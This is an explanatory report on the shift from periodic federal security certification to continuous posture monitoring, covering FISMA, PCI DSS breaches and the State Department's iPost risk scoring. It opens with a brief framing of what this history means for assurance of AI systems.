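# From checklist compliance to continuous security posture management, and what carries over to AI assurance

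## Security controls, assurance and the problem of outdated evidence

Security assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a computer system's safeguards are in place and work. For a long time, organisations had an assessor check a system against a fixed list of requirements every few years, and a responsible official signed the result. Since about 2008, security teams have moved much of this work to automated checks that run weekly or daily, with scores and deadlines attached. This newer approach is called continuous posture management.

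In *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) argue that point-in-time audits cannot keep pace with AI systems that act on their own, and they propose that AI assurance copy the structure that security adopted. Whether this would work depends on the details of that structure and on how well it has served security.

Much of the vocabulary comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security guidance for US federal agencies. Other organisations may use the guidance voluntarily.

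### The terms, applied to one server

Suppose a company keeps its customers' invoices on a server and sets three rules for it. Administrators must install security patches within two weeks of release. Anyone who logs in must give a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. The server's storage must not be accessible from the public internet.

Each of these safeguards is a control. In NIST's online glossary, *security controls* are the safeguards that protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system and its information. For the invoices, this means that outsiders cannot read them, nobody can improperly alter them, and staff can get at them when they need to. A control need not be technical. *Information Security Continuous Monitoring (ISCM) for Federal Information Systems and Organizations* (Dempsey, Chawla and colleagues, 2011), NIST's main guide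 to the subject, includes staff screening among the controls that an organisation has to assess.

"Vulnerability" has a wide sense and a narrow one. In their glossary, Dempsey and colleagues use it for any weakness in a system, its procedures or its controls that a threat could exploit, but in their appendix on tools they use it only for software flaws. If the invoice server's storage is open to the public, the server is vulnerable in the wide sense even if its software has no flaws. Scanners usually count vulnerabilities in the narrow sense, so a lower count may not mean that an organisation has fewer weaknesses overall.

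A person could check the state of the server by logging in, and software can do much the same by reading the installed versions, login settings and storage permissions. Data collected automatically in this way are called control telemetry. They mean little until someone has written down, in a form that a machine can check, how the server should be configured. That description is the intended state. Suppose an engineer opens the storage to send a file to a supplier and forgets to close it. The server has drifted, and the next comparison of telemetry with the intended state will produce a finding, which is a recorded difference between the two.

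The assessor is the person or team that judges the controls by examining documents and settings, interviewing staff and running tests. Dempsey and colleagues require assessors to be independent of the system's operation but not of the organisation, so the company's internal auditors would qualify. Operators may assess their own system if an independent assessor validates the results. This matters for automated checking because the people who run the tools are often checking their own work.

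After an assessor reports on the server, someone still has to decide whether it may run. In the US government, a senior official makes this decision, which is called an authorization to operate. According to NIST's *authorization to operate* entry, the official explicitly accepts the risk to the agency, individuals, other organisations and the nation. Some risk always remains, and the authorization identifies who judged it tolerable. In the invoice company, the finance director might make this decision.

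Posture is the current overall condition of an organisation's controls. NIST's definition of *security posture* is somewhat broader, since it includes people and the capacity to react as the situation changes. Lupo and colleagues use the word for an activity, the continuous assurance of controls. It is clearer to keep "posture" for the condition and to call the activity "posture management", which combines continuous monitoring with scoring, thresholds and repair.

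A risk threshold is a level of measured risk at which a specified action must be taken. For example, a server must come off the network if a serious patch is still missing after 30 days. Most organisations have some notion of their risk tolerance, the amount of risk they will accept to get a result they want, but that is too general for an administrator to act on.

### Checking controls, watching for intruders and simulating attacks

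Outsiders often confuse posture monitoring, intrusion detection and penetration testing. Posture monitoring checks the state of the defences, such as whether patches are installed, two-factor login is active and access to storage is restricted. Intrusion detection software searches records of events, such as logins and connections, for signs of an incident, either by matching known attack patterns or by flagging unusual behaviour. In a penetration test, assessors attack the system, with permission and within agreed limits, to try to get round its security features.

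One of these can find nothing wrong while another finds a problem. Suppose a thief has tricked an employee out of a password and a phone code. Every posture check passes while the thief reads the invoices, because the invoice server is patched, the second factor is on and the storage is closed. Intrusion detection might catch him, because the login comes from an unfamiliar country at three in the morning. When the engineer leaves the storage open, a posture check can report the fault at once, but intrusion detection has nothing to report until somebody gets in through the gap. A penetration tester might find a problem that both would miss, such as an old test account that is exempt from the second login factor and that nobody thought to mention in the intended state.

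Posture monitoring and intrusion detection overlap somewhat. An intrusion detection system is a control, and whether it is switched on and up to date is part of security posture. Dempsey and colleagues also list event management, incident management and malware detection among eleven areas of automation that support continuous monitoring, and they treat the output of intrusion detection as evidence about how well other controls are working. But good posture data do not remove the need for other security work. In *Information Security* (2011), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, repeats a caution from the Department of Homeland Security that risk scoring is no substitute for incident response, contingency planning or personnel security.

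### Whether a control suits the risk, works and can last

Lupo and colleagues, drawing on the auditing literature, say a control should be adequate, effective and sustainable. An adequate control fits the risk it is meant to reduce. An effective control works as intended, as shown by operational evidence. A sustainable control is one the organisation can maintain without prohibitive cost or too much manual labour.

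The login rule on the invoice server shows how a control can have one of these properties and lack another. If the second factor is a code sent by text message, and the likely attackers know how to take over a phone number, the control may work as designed and still be inadequate. If the company chose a stronger method but one old login page still accepts a password alone, the control is adequate in design but ineffective in practice. Problems with sustainability tend to appear at scale. One administrator can patch one server by hand every fortnight, but could not keep up that routine for four thousand servers.

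Usage differs here too. Dempsey and colleagues use "effectiveness" to cover both correct implementation and the adequacy of the security plan for the organisation's needs, so anyone who calls a control effective in a federal report ought to have answered two of Lupo's questions. Whether they have depends heavily on their evidence. Telemetry bears most directly on implementation. A scanner can establish that the second factor is switched on and, with more effort, that the server refuses a password alone. Establishing that the intended state was the right one requires a judgement about attackers and consequences, which a scanner cannot make, because a program that compares settings with a written description does not test the description itself.

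### Why evidence ages

Dempsey and colleagues call for continued assessment because an initial authorization rests on evidence from one point in time, while the system and its surroundings keep changing. The GAO auditors make the same point when they call a thorough point-in-time assessment necessary but not sufficient. The simple calculation below illustrates the size of the problem using an invented drift rate.

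If each control has a 1% chance of drifting in any month, the share still as the assessor left them after *n* months is 0.99^*n*, or about 70% after 36 months. The chance that none of the invoice server's three controls has drifted by then is 0.99^108, or about 34%.

The interval between checks also determines how long a drift goes unnoticed. If a drift is equally likely to happen at any moment between two checks, it goes undetected for half the interval on average. That is 3.5 days under a weekly scan and 18 months under a three-year cycle. Three years was the longest gap that federal policy allowed between reauthorizations, according to Route Fifty's *Continuous monitoring*.

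| Interval between checks | Average time a drift goes unnoticed | Controls still as assessed at the end of the interval | Controls out of place on an average day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | 18 months | 70% | 16% |
| One year | 6 months | 89% | 6% |
| One month | 15 days | 99% | 0.5% |
| One week | 3.5 days | 99.8% | 0.1% |

*Illustrative arithmetic: a 1% chance of drift per control per month, independent drift, perfect checks and immediate repair of whatever a check finds.*

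Several of these assumptions are generous. Independence means that the drift of one control makes no other drift more likely. In practice a single faulty update can reset a thousand machines in one night. This does not alter the expected share of 70%, but it makes the outcome much more uneven: long stretches in which nearly everything holds, and then a sudden large failure. It also undoes the figure of 34% for the three controls together. Nor is the rate the same for every control. Dempsey and colleagues call a control volatile if it is likely to change often once it is in place, and they contrast configuration settings, which change all the time, with the screening of personnel, which may stay the same for years. (The half-interval rule is itself an approximation. With a constant 1% monthly chance, first drifts fall slightly early in a three-year cycle, and the average wait is nearer 19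 months than 18.)

The least realistic assumption is that checks never miss drift. If a weekly scan catches a given drift only four times in five, and the misses are random, the average wait rises from 3.5 days to a little over five, which is tolerable. But misses are seldom random. A scanner that cannot reach the invoice server this week will probably fail to reach it next week too, and the true interval between checks then depends on how long it takes somebody to notice that the server isn't being scanned.

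Evidence can also go out of date when nothing on the server has changed. A vendor may publish a patch that the server lacks, or attackers may learn a technique that makes its login method too weak for the risk. More frequent scans will find the missing patch once the scanner has been updated to check for it, but they will not flag the login method, because the server still matches an intended state that is now out of date.

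These figures measure how long a problem goes undetected, but not how much harm earlier detection prevents. Cutting the average detection delay from 18 months to 3.5 days would stop nearly all attackers if they usually take a month to find open storage, but would still leave most of them time to get in if they usually find it within a day.

### What "continuous" means

Dempsey and colleagues define "continuous" and "ongoing" to mean that an organisation assesses its controls and risks at "a frequency sufficient to support risk-based security decisions", which need not mean at every instant. They add that data collection, however frequent, still happens at discrete intervals. The current federal catalogue of controls keeps this meaning and notes that different types of control may need different frequencies, as the text in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-7* shows.

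The right interval therefore depends on the decision the data will inform. Dempsey and colleagues recommend more frequent checks for volatile controls, for systems whose failure would do more damage, for components that other defences rely on, and for controls with known weaknesses. If a manufacturer issues patches monthly, the organisation might scan for them at least monthly. The interval can differ even within one control. For user accounts, the list of account types hardly ever changes and needs only occasional review, but people leave often, so somebody has to check more frequently that their accounts are closed. Intervals can also lengthen. If six months of weekly inventories show almost no changes, a check every two weeks or every month may be enough.

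Early schedules for continuous monitoring still left days between some checks. *Just how continuous should continuous security monitoring be?* (2010), an article in the federal technology publication FCW, gives the schedule used by the US State Department, an early adopter. The department tested its Microsoft computers three times a day, checked for vulnerabilities at least weekly, and checked configuration settings at least every 15 days. Its chief information security officer, John Streufert, recalled that two or three scans a year had not been unusual before. By the half-interval rule, the average time to detect a drifted setting was at most about a week under the new schedule, compared with two or three months under the earlier scans.

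NIST's definition usefully ties the frequency of monitoring to the decisions it supports, but it sets no minimum. An organisation that checks its controls once a year can call its monitoring continuous if it is willing to argue that its decisions do not need more recent evidence. Anyone reading a claim of continuous monitoring therefore has to ask how often each control is checked.

### The monitoring loop

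Posture management is a loop. On the invoice server, tools collect telemetry and compare it with the intended state. A scoring rule ranks the findings, so that open storage comes ahead of a minor missing patch. Someone with the authority decides whether to repair a finding, tolerate it temporarily as a recorded exception, or take the server out of service. An administrator makes the repair, and a new check confirms that it worked. Radack's *Continuous Monitoring of Information Security* describes the official version for federal agencies, which includes two steps before data collection. Managers define a strategy based on their risk tolerance, then set the metrics and monitoring frequencies.

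The last step is to check the monitoring program itself. Dempsey and colleagues require organisations to do this, and they compare metrics from unassessed controls to readings from an uncalibrated scale. For the invoice server, this means confirming that the scanner reached the machine, that its rules still match the intended state, and that the intended state still suits the risk.

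## How periodic certification worked and why it lost support

Before US agencies used a loop like this, they relied on a procedure called certification and accreditation. In certification, an assessor examined a system's controls. Accreditation was the older name for the authorization to operate.

### The steps of a federal certification

Suppose the invoice server belonged to a federal agency. Its owner first rated the harm if outsiders read the invoices, if somebody altered them, and if staff could not reach them. Each rating was low, moderate or high, and the highest set the category of the whole system. The category determined the starting list of controls from NIST's catalogue, Special Publication 800-53. This list was much longer for a high-impact system than for a low-impact one. The owner could add or remove controls with a written reason.

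The owner then wrote a security plan that described the server and explained how it met each control. An assessor examined the controls and reported which ones fell short. The owner listed these weaknesses, with a deadline and a responsible person for each. Finally, a senior official read the whole package and authorized the server, authorized it for a short time on conditions, or refused authorization.

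An authorization lasted up to three years unless the system changed substantially. Between authorizations, agencies had to test security at least once a year and report weaknesses every quarter to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises agencies for the White House. John Streufert of the State Department described this routine in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *More Security, Less Waste* (2010), the record of an October 2009 hearing.

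Nearly every step produced a document. TaoSecurity's *FISMA Redux* (2007), a blog post by a security consultant, quotes a handbook in which Laura Taylor calls the work a "documentation and paperwork nightmare". She advised agencies to hire outside consultants because putting together one package was a full-time job. The post describes the results as 500-page reports based on self-assessment.

Under NIST's 2004 guidance, the procedure continued after the signature with a fourth and final phase, in which the agency kept monitoring the controls. FCW's *FISMA compliance* (2004) reports a complaint from Alan Paller, research director of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, that agencies had overlooked this phase, which he considered the most important. The system was therefore periodic partly because of how agencies carried out the rules, under which the signature had a deadline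 but monitoring did not.

### Circular A-130 and the 2002 Act

The three-year interval predates the law that most critics blamed for it. OMB had set it in Circular A-130, its general policy on federal information. The 1996 revision of the circular's security appendix required a manager to authorize each system in writing, and to do so again at least every three years.

Congress then passed the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 because, according to GAO, it was concerned by reports of significant vulnerabilities in federal systems. Vivek Kundra, the federal chief information officer from 2009, says in *Vivek Kundra Testimony on More Security, Less Waste* that the Act followed a similar law that had lapsed that year. The Act required each agency to run a security program based on risk, review it annually and report the results. According to Route Fifty, the Act left the method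 to OMB, which chose certification every three years. This distinction often got lost, even within Route Fifty, where a 2009 article attributes the three-year rule to the Act itself.

Tom Davis, the Virginia congressman who was the Act's principal author, defended the emphasis on procedure before the Senate committee. He said that in 2002 the government had no coordinated approach to cyber attacks and that agencies "needed to walk before they could run".

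The policy succeeded by the measure OMB had chosen. Karen Evans, who ran information technology policy at OMB, reported that in fiscal 2007 over 90% of federal systems had gone through certification and accreditation, and that the next aim was 100%, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*. The auditors' results were much worse. Diane Watson, the subcommittee's chairwoman, said at a March 2010 hearing that 23 of 24 agencies had weaknesses in their agency-wide security programs, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Federal Information Security* (2011). Both figures can be true, because an official could sign for a system while knowing its weaknesses. But when nearly every system is accredited, accreditation is little evidence that a system is safe.

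Officials also signed off on some systems with little evidence about their risks. Government Executive's *FISMA Fizzles* (2006) cites a June 2004 GAO review that found systems accredited using outdated risk assessments and officials who had authorized systems without real documentation of the risk.

### Report cards and what agencies did to raise their grades

Each spring the House Government Reform Committee published a score card on how well agencies complied with the Act. Davis, who wrote the Act, chaired the committee for several of those years, and a House hearing record shows him announcing the score card's release. OMB also scored agencies every quarter.

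Bruce Brody told Government Executive that bad grades brought criticism from all sides, so an agency would spend money and produce the required paperwork until its grade rose. "You can cook the grades," said Brody, a former Energy Department security chief who by then worked for INPUT, a firm that analysed the government market. Because the count was by system, the quickest way to raise a grade was to hire a contractor for each system. If a test found a hole in one server, the agency patched that server and often did not look for the same hole elsewhere.

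Agencies could get no credit for work that protected many systems at once. Paller complained to FCW that an agency got no points for automating its patches, because patching was part of the shared infrastructure rather than any one system. The Transportation Department had low scores for years while it planned ways to cut duplicate certifications, according to its former chief information officer, Dan Matthews.

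John Gilligan, a former chief information officer of the Air Force, made the related argument to the House committee that OMB emphasised what was easy to measure because it wanted grades. He also said that OMB had told agencies to implement the entire NIST catalogue of over 300 controls, which no agency could do. This is probably an exaggeration, since a system's category narrows the list, but even the shorter lists were long and gave system owners little help in deciding what to fix first.

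GAO, which had less at stake, reached a similar view of the measures. Gregory Wilshusen, its director for information security, told the Senate committee that OMB's measures recorded whether an agency had carried out a control activity, but not how well. At the same hearing, Kundra gave the example that an agency could truthfully report having a patch management program, when the useful question was how many days it took to install a patch.

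### What certification cost the State Department

The State Department's first round of certification shows how much labour it took. The Foreign Service Journal (2005) reports that Jane Norris, then the department's security chief, led a team of 155, many on loan from the department's security service. The team reviewed every computer system between May 2003 and September 2004, met OMB's deadline, and spent about half of the $62 million OMB had estimated. A staff of about 80 then kept the certifications up to date.

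Route Fifty's *State at odds with GAO over its pioneering security system* reports that the department still received four Fs and one D- in its first five years under the Act. The score cards also covered matters such as staff training and incident reports, so a department could fail even if it certified its systems on time. Norris conceded that the documentation "can be construed as a paperwork exercise", and added that some agencies might meet OMB's requirements while whitewashing their vulnerabilities. She defended her department by pointing to an independent assessment by its Inspector General.

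Streufert, who later held the same post, had binders brought to the Senate hearing. They held about 2,000 pages on a single system. He said the department had spent $133 million over six years on certification and accreditation studies of its 150 major systems. The reports came to 95,000 pages and filled 50 feet of shelf. The spending works out to $1,400 a page, or nearly $890,000 a system.

The well-known cost per page is a poor measure of waste, because certification included testing systems as well as writing reports, and a test that finds a serious vulnerability may be very valuable even if it fills few pages. The totals are also hard to reconcile. Senator Thomas Carper, who chaired the hearing, put three years of State's reports at $38 million, and the first round had cost about $31 million. Two rounds at such prices would come to roughly half of Streufert's total, so the figures presumably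 cover different work.

Estimates for the whole government have weaker evidence behind them. Carper said that certification cost taxpayers $1.3 billion a year, but gave no source. At the same hearing he complained that OMB did not track what agencies spent on security, and Kundra confirmed that it had collected only aggregate figures. Carper also put total security spending since the Act at about $40 billion over seven years. By his figures, certification took a little under a quarter of that money. This is hard to reconcile with Paller's 2006 remark to Government Executive that "we're blowing 90 percent of the money", unless he meant 90% of certification spending. The Center for Regulatory Effectiveness' *SANS Institute Educates Congress on Cost Effective Continuous Monitoring* reproduces other testimony in which Paller said contractors earned over $1,000 a page for millions of pages. He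 credited a Senate chairman with documenting this, so the rate may well come from State's one set of binders.

Streufert himself objected that the reports were out of date within days of publication. He thought their content was extraordinarily accurate, but he worried that they would give readers a false sense of security.

### Certificates in the private sector

Companies also had their own arrangements. One was the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which dates from 2004 and applies to any business that stores, processes or transmits card data. The large card networks wrote it and enforce it by contract through the banks that handle merchants' payments. The biggest merchants hire an approved assessor every year, while small ones generally fill in a self-assessment questionnaire. Many merchants also need quarterly scans of their internet-facing systems, which makes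 PCI DSS less purely periodic than the federal procedure was.

ISO 27001 is an international standard for how organisations manage security. An auditor checks that managers identify their risks, choose controls to match and review the results. A certificate is therefore better evidence of the management process than of the state of any given server. It lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year in between. The organisation chooses the certificate's scope, and a buyer who does not read the scope closely may believe that a certificate for one data centre covers the whole company.

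A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on a service provider's controls, based on criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. For a Type I report, the auditor judges whether the controls are suitably designed and in place on a single date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether they operated over a period, usually between three and twelve months. The auditor might pick 25 employees who left during the year and check whether the provider closed their accounts on time.

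| Scheme | What the assessor judges | Who assesses | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal certification | One system against controls for its category | Agency staff or a contractor; an official then accepts the risk | Up to three years, with some tests each year |
| PCI DSS | Systems that handle card data | An approved assessor, or the firm itself if small | Yearly, often with quarterly scans |
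| ISO 27001 | The management of security within a chosen scope | An accredited certification body | Three years, with yearly audits between |
| SOC 2 Type I | Design of controls | An accounting firm | A single date |
| SOC 2 Type II | Design and operation of controls | An accounting firm | A past period, usually 3 to 12 months |

A Type II report partly answers the complaint about snapshots, because a control that worked on the day of the audit but failed for the rest of the year should show up in the sample. But the customer reads the report after the period has ended. In all three schemes, the audited company also usually chooses and pays its assessor, who wants to be hired again the next year.

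### Heartland, Target and the card industry's reply

Heartland Payment Systems handled card payments for merchants. Its assessors found it compliant with PCI DSS in April 2008. In January 2009 the company announced that intruders had planted software on its network to copy card numbers as they passed through. US prosecutors later charged Albert Gonzalez and others with stealing more than 130 million card numbers from Heartland and several retailers.

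Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies in March 2009. Ellen Richey, Visa's head of risk, said that month that no company had yet been found compliant at the time of its breach. Heartland's chief executive, Robert Carr, blamed the assessors for telling the company it was compliant. Both companies had a financial stake in whether Heartland had been compliant, because the card networks' rules exposed a non-compliant company to fines and to claims from the banks that had to replace cards.

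The retailer Target had a more recent certificate, having passed its PCI assessment in September 2013, according to its chief executive, Gregg Steinhafel. That November, intruders got in with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor, and before Christmas they had copied some 40 million card numbers from the tills. Target's detection software raised alarms during the attack, but nobody acted on them in time. A newer certificate would hardly have helped, nor would more telemetry without someone to respond to it.

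Richey's claim may well be true, but it is weaker evidence for the standard than it seems. Investigators who arrive after a breach look for a requirement that the company failed to meet, and PCI DSS has roughly two hundred detailed ones. If each has the 1% monthly chance of drift assumed earlier, only about 13% of companies would still meet them all a month after the assessment, so most companies that nobody had attacked would fail the same inspection. To show that compliance protects companies, the industry would need statistical studies comparing breached companies with similar ones that were not breached.

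A certified company can turn out to be non-compliant because its controls drifted after the assessment or because the assessor was wrong on the day. Prosecutors dated the first attack on Heartland's corporate network to December 2007, four months before the company was certified, so it is at least plausible that the assessor missed a weakness. Checking more often corrects drift but does little if the assessor or scanner looks in the wrong place each time.

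The penalties were also less firm than admirers believed. Heartland had kept processing payments while it was off Visa's list. In October 2009, Davis recommended the card industry's approach to the Senate committee, arguing that a business that broke the standard lost the ability to take cards.

### Who gained from the paperwork

Criticism of federal certification began within a year of the Act. In Route Fifty's *FISMA priorities need to be realigned, House committee told* (2003), a speaker named Ammon said that certification had little value for systems already in use and that agencies were "slavishly spending scarce resources" on reports that stated the obvious. Paller, who became the most persistent critic, said at an industry conference in 2007 that agencies were measuring certification reports, checklists and attendance at training. He recommended measuring continuously and basing the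 metrics on attacks, according to FCW's *Improve FISMA processes now, experts say* (2007).

In *Testimony of Alan Paller* (2010), to a House subcommittee, Paller claimed that contractors' compliance writers earned 50 to 80% more than the people who secured systems, and that able technicians were moving into report-writing as a result. He gave no source for the pay gap. He said the practice had spread beyond government, citing the security chief of a southern power company, who had told him of having to hire a writer instead of a security specialist.

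Paller went further that June. Nextgov's *Bill Puts Contractors Out of Work?* (2010) reports his claim that the firms that wrote the reports were fighting a Senate bill to replace them. It also includes his story about a meeting of about 150 federal security contractors and officers. When the host asked who was doing continuous monitoring, about 130 raised their hands. According to Paller, they meant that they typed their quarterly, annual or three-yearly reports into a computer instead of printing them. The column's author, Adam Ross, also worked for SANS, so the column does not independently confirm Paller's account.

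Others agreed about the motive. In *Despite Stiffer Reporting Requirements, Many Agencies Still Slow To Implement Continuous Monitoring*, Wilson quotes Bruce Levinson of the watchdog group Center for Regulatory Effectiveness on a "big pushback" from contractors with a vested interest. Levinson thought agency heads resisted too, because they had been part of the paper process for so long. Tom Kellermann, whose company sold mobile security to the government, said contractors were making big money from policy reviews and did not want to give it up.

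The motive is plausible, since a contractor paid per system and per report loses income when an agency automates. The evidence of organised resistance is weaker, and none of these accounts names a firm that lobbied against reform. At the House committee's hearing, Christopher Fountain, whose company SecureInfo sold information assurance to agencies, praised the existing Act but also supported the bill to amend it. So did TechAmerica, the industry's trade association.

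The critics also had commercial interests. SANS trained the kind of technicians Paller wanted agencies to hire, and had more than 118,000 alumni. He faulted federal audits for ignoring a list of twenty critical controls, and by 2012 SANS was running the work on that list. Several of the people Wilson quotes sold monitoring tools. At the same House hearing, John Duncan, a Tennessee Republican, asked whether cybersecurity was "just something for companies to make money off of".

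### What its defenders said

Scott Charbo, chief information officer at Homeland Security, defended the Act by telling Government Executive that an agency in full compliance with it was a secure agency. But his own department had still been compiling an inventory of its systems when members of a U.S. House of Representatives subcommittee called for it to be a good model of information security rather than a poor one.

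Most defenders of certification made the more modest argument that a common checklist sets a minimum, and that without one an agency could neglect whatever its managers found dull. Fountain credited NIST with a thorough set of guidelines and blamed the report card for the paperwork. Gus Guissanie of the Defense Department told the same hearing that poor implementation did not justify a major change in the law, and that strict testing before a system went into service remained essential. Kundra wanted continuous monitoring, but he compared certification to the checks before an aircraft's first flight, which are necessary even though the crew still has to watch the gauges afterwards. Certification also made the managers who owned a system consider its risks before it went live.

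A shared list also allows comparison. A bank with two hundred suppliers cannot inspect each one, but it can ask them all for the same kind of report. This benefit was weaker for federal agencies because, according to Brody, those with good grades were not necessarily more secure. Streufert told the senators that common criteria still had to be agreed before anyone could compare departments' security.

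The third argument, that scanners miss much of what a certification covers, has lasted best. Davis pointed out that many publicised breaches came from lost laptops, stolen phones and computers that departing staff never returned. A person also has to ask whether the agency has a workable plan for a long power cut and has rehearsed it. Even among the twenty controls the critics favoured, Streufert counted only fifteen that software could verify.

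Route Fifty reported that Ron Ross, who led NIST's work under the Act, complained at a 2012 security symposium in Washington that compliance had become a bad word in the city. He said that checking a broken lock often does not make it stronger, so agencies had to build sound systems before they monitored them.

Streufert shared some of this caution. He told the senators that the worst mistake would be for agencies to do less than they already did. But he had more reason than most to want the binders gone. Unless the rules changed, his staff would spend eight months producing the 2,000 pages on that one system for a third time, even though the department's new scoring program was already collecting many of the same facts every two to fifteen days.

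## The State Department's risk scoring program, 2008 to 2011

The scoring program that Streufert described to the senators had started in 2008. Its software, iPost, gathered data on tens of thousands of Windows computers, gave points to each weakness it found, and turned the points into a letter grade for every embassy and office. Homeland Security based its design for scoring federal networks partly on State's work. According to the federal cybersecurity agency CISA (2023), the score that civilian agencies later adopted also drew on iPost.

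GAO's *State Has Taken Steps to Implement a Continuous Monitoring Application* (2011) audited the program at the request of Carper and two other senators. The auditors largely approved of what iPost did for administrators but had serious doubts about what its scores meant.

### Why headquarters graded the embassies

Streufert was responsible for a network with about 70,000 users, spread over 40 locations in the continental United States and 260 abroad. "Our direct control over our software and infrastructure is very small," he told a conference in November 2009, according to Route Fifty. Penetration tests had shown that 80% of successful attacks exploited known vulnerabilities, so there was a lot to gain from fixing problems that scanners could already find. But the people who could fix them worked at the embassies, not on Streufert's own staff.

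Headquarters also wanted to protect its reputation. In its written reply to the audit, which GAO printed in full, the department recalled its poor grades from Congress and said it had needed to stop its senior technical staff at headquarters from being blamed for an F. It also said it had needed to make local offices responsible for problems that only they could fix. Local administrators therefore took on both the work and the grade. In return, they got scanning tools and data that officials told the auditors they had never had before.

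State did all this under the existing law. Streufert suggested at the conference that Congress might not need to change the Act if agencies treated its annual test as a minimum.

### Where the data came from

The department built iPost with contractors because, when it started, it could find no commercial product that did the job. The data came mainly from three tools:

- Active Directory, Microsoft's register of the user and computer accounts on a network, supplied the age of each password.
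- Systems Management Server (SMS), another Microsoft product, reported missing patches, old anti-virus files and non-standard software. It relied on an agent, a small program installed on each computer.
- A separate scanner probed the computers over the network for known vulnerabilities and incorrect settings.

iPost reconciled these records and assigned each computer, or host, to a site. A site could be an embassy, a domestic office or all the computers of one bureau, and there were nearly 500. Hosts that nobody was known to be responsible for went into virtual "unassigned" sites. An administrator could look up a patch to see which hosts lacked it, or open a single host to see everything wrong with it.

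The program scored ten components. According to iPost's documentation, each covered an area of risk with readily available data, and officials told GAO that they had begun with whatever the existing tools could measure. This got the program running quickly with limited money. Gilligan accused OMB of choosing the measures for its report cards the same way.

### The scoring rules and a worked example

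These were the rules as of August 2010, in slightly simplified form.

| Component | What added points | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Each known vulnerability on the host | About 0.01 to 10, by severity |
| Patches | Each missing or incomplete patch | Low 3, medium 6, high 9, critical 10 |
| Security settings | Each failed check | 0.43 to 0.9 on one iPost screen |
| Anti-virus | An out-of-date file of virus signatures | 6 a day, after 6 days' grace |
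| Standard software | Each missing or unapproved version of a standard program | 5 |
| User accounts | A password more than 60 days old | 1 a day; 200 if no date was on record; 5 more if the password never expired |
| Computer accounts | A computer password more than 35 days old | 1 a day |
| SMS reporting | An agent that failed to report correctly | 100, plus 10 a day since its last correct report, after 5 to 30 days' grace |
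| Vulnerability reporting | No vulnerability scan for 15 days | 5, plus 1 for each further 7 days |
| Settings reporting | No settings scan for 30 days | 5, plus 1 for each further 15 days |

The State Department calculated the points for a vulnerability from its rating in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public scale of severity that runs up to 10. The department confirmed in its reply that it cubed this rating and divided by 100.

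The department cubed severity scores because simple addition understated the danger of severe vulnerabilities. Two vulnerabilities of severity 4 add up to 8, but State considered a single vulnerability of severity 8 far more dangerous. After cubing and dividing by 100, the pair scores 1.28 and the single one 5.12, so it takes eight vulnerabilities of severity 4 to match one of severity 8. The worst possible vulnerability still scores 10, which kept the scale familiar.

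Suppose the invoice server stood in an embassy and had these faults:

| Fault | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| One vulnerability of severity 10 | 10³/100 | 10.00 |
| One vulnerability of severity 8 | 8³/100 | 5.12 |
| Two vulnerabilities of severity 4 | 2 × 4³/100 | 1.28 |
| One critical patch missing | Fixed | 10.00 |
| Virus signatures 9 days out of date | 3 days × 6 | 18.00 |
| One unapproved version of a standard program | Fixed | 5.00 |
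| **Total** | | **49.40** |

The old virus signatures added more points to the embassy's risk score than the worst vulnerability on the scale would. A user account with no recorded password date would add 200 points, as many as twenty such vulnerabilities. Probably no one thought the account was twenty times as dangerous as one of them.

Staff from two bureaus had agreed on the points in working groups. GAO found little sign in the minutes of how far the groups had considered the likelihood of an attack or the harm it would do, and officials admitted they had not fully considered either. CVSS lets an organisation adjust a severity rating to its own circumstances, but State used the standard ratings. No rule in the table gave extra weight to hosts whose loss would do more damage. The documentation was also inconsistent. A second screen and the scoring guide each gave a different range of points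 for a failed security setting, and the highest figure was 4.31.

The points make more sense as incentives that headquarters set to get work done. In its reply, State calls the arrangement a "market of risk". When officials became more worried about a problem, they could raise its weight in the grade so that managers would attend to it, according to FedTech's *State Department Keeps an Eye Out for Cyberthreats* (2012). The department did something similar after January 2010, when Google disclosed that attackers had broken into its systems in what became known as Operation Aurora. State needed to patch Internet Explorer on 94,200 workstations quickly, so it set aside the usual scale of 0 to 10 and gave the missing patch a special threat designation. Points set this way can be useful even if they estimate risk poorly, but their total does not measure how much risk a site carries.

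### What a missed scan cost

Suppose next that the scanner can no longer reach the invoice server, though the SMS agent still works. At first nothing changes, because iPost kept the results of the last scan until State judged them too old to be useful. iPost then deleted them and scored the host for not reporting.

If iPost has dropped the old results by the 29th day, the server's 16.4 points for vulnerabilities disappear and the site gets 7 points for the missed scans. The site's score falls by 9.4 points although nobody has repaired anything. The rule therefore rewarded sites for losing contact with their most vulnerable machines. A server with five vulnerabilities of maximum severity would go from 50 points to 7, and the penalty for missed vulnerability scans would take 330 days to reach 50. A site that lost contact with a server with no vulnerabilities would be penalised, because that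 server's score would rise from 0 to 7.

An SMS agent that had been silent for 29 days would have added 390 points, more than fifty times as many as the missed scans. An administrator who wanted to avoid the scanner would therefore keep the agent running. GAO reported no case of anyone doing this, and an honest mistake could have had the same effect. According to iPost's documentation, the scanner missed hosts because they were switched off, because their addresses were outside the range it searched, or because it lacked permission to examine them. A wrong address range can go unnoticed for months, especially if the site's score improves. State could have removed the reward for missed scans by keeping each host's last known vulnerability points until the next successful scan.

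### Averages and letter grades

iPost added up a site's points and divided by its number of hosts, so that a large embassy and a small consulate could be compared. A sample report that GAO reproduces gives one site 14,151.6 points in total and 24.3 per host, which implies about 582 hosts. The site ranked 181st of 464.

Missed scans account for 7.2 of the points per host in that report and known vulnerabilities for only 3.3. The site would have averaged 3.0 for missed vulnerability scans if 60% of its hosts had just passed the 15-day limit, or if 30% had gone 50 days without a scan. A site in the better half of the ranking may therefore have had a large share of its machines unexamined, in which case the 3.3 would be a poor measure of how many vulnerabilities it had.

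Averaging is fair to administrators, but it hides a single bad machine, which may be all an intruder needs. The invoice server's 49.4 points would add less than a tenth of a point to the average of a 582-host site.

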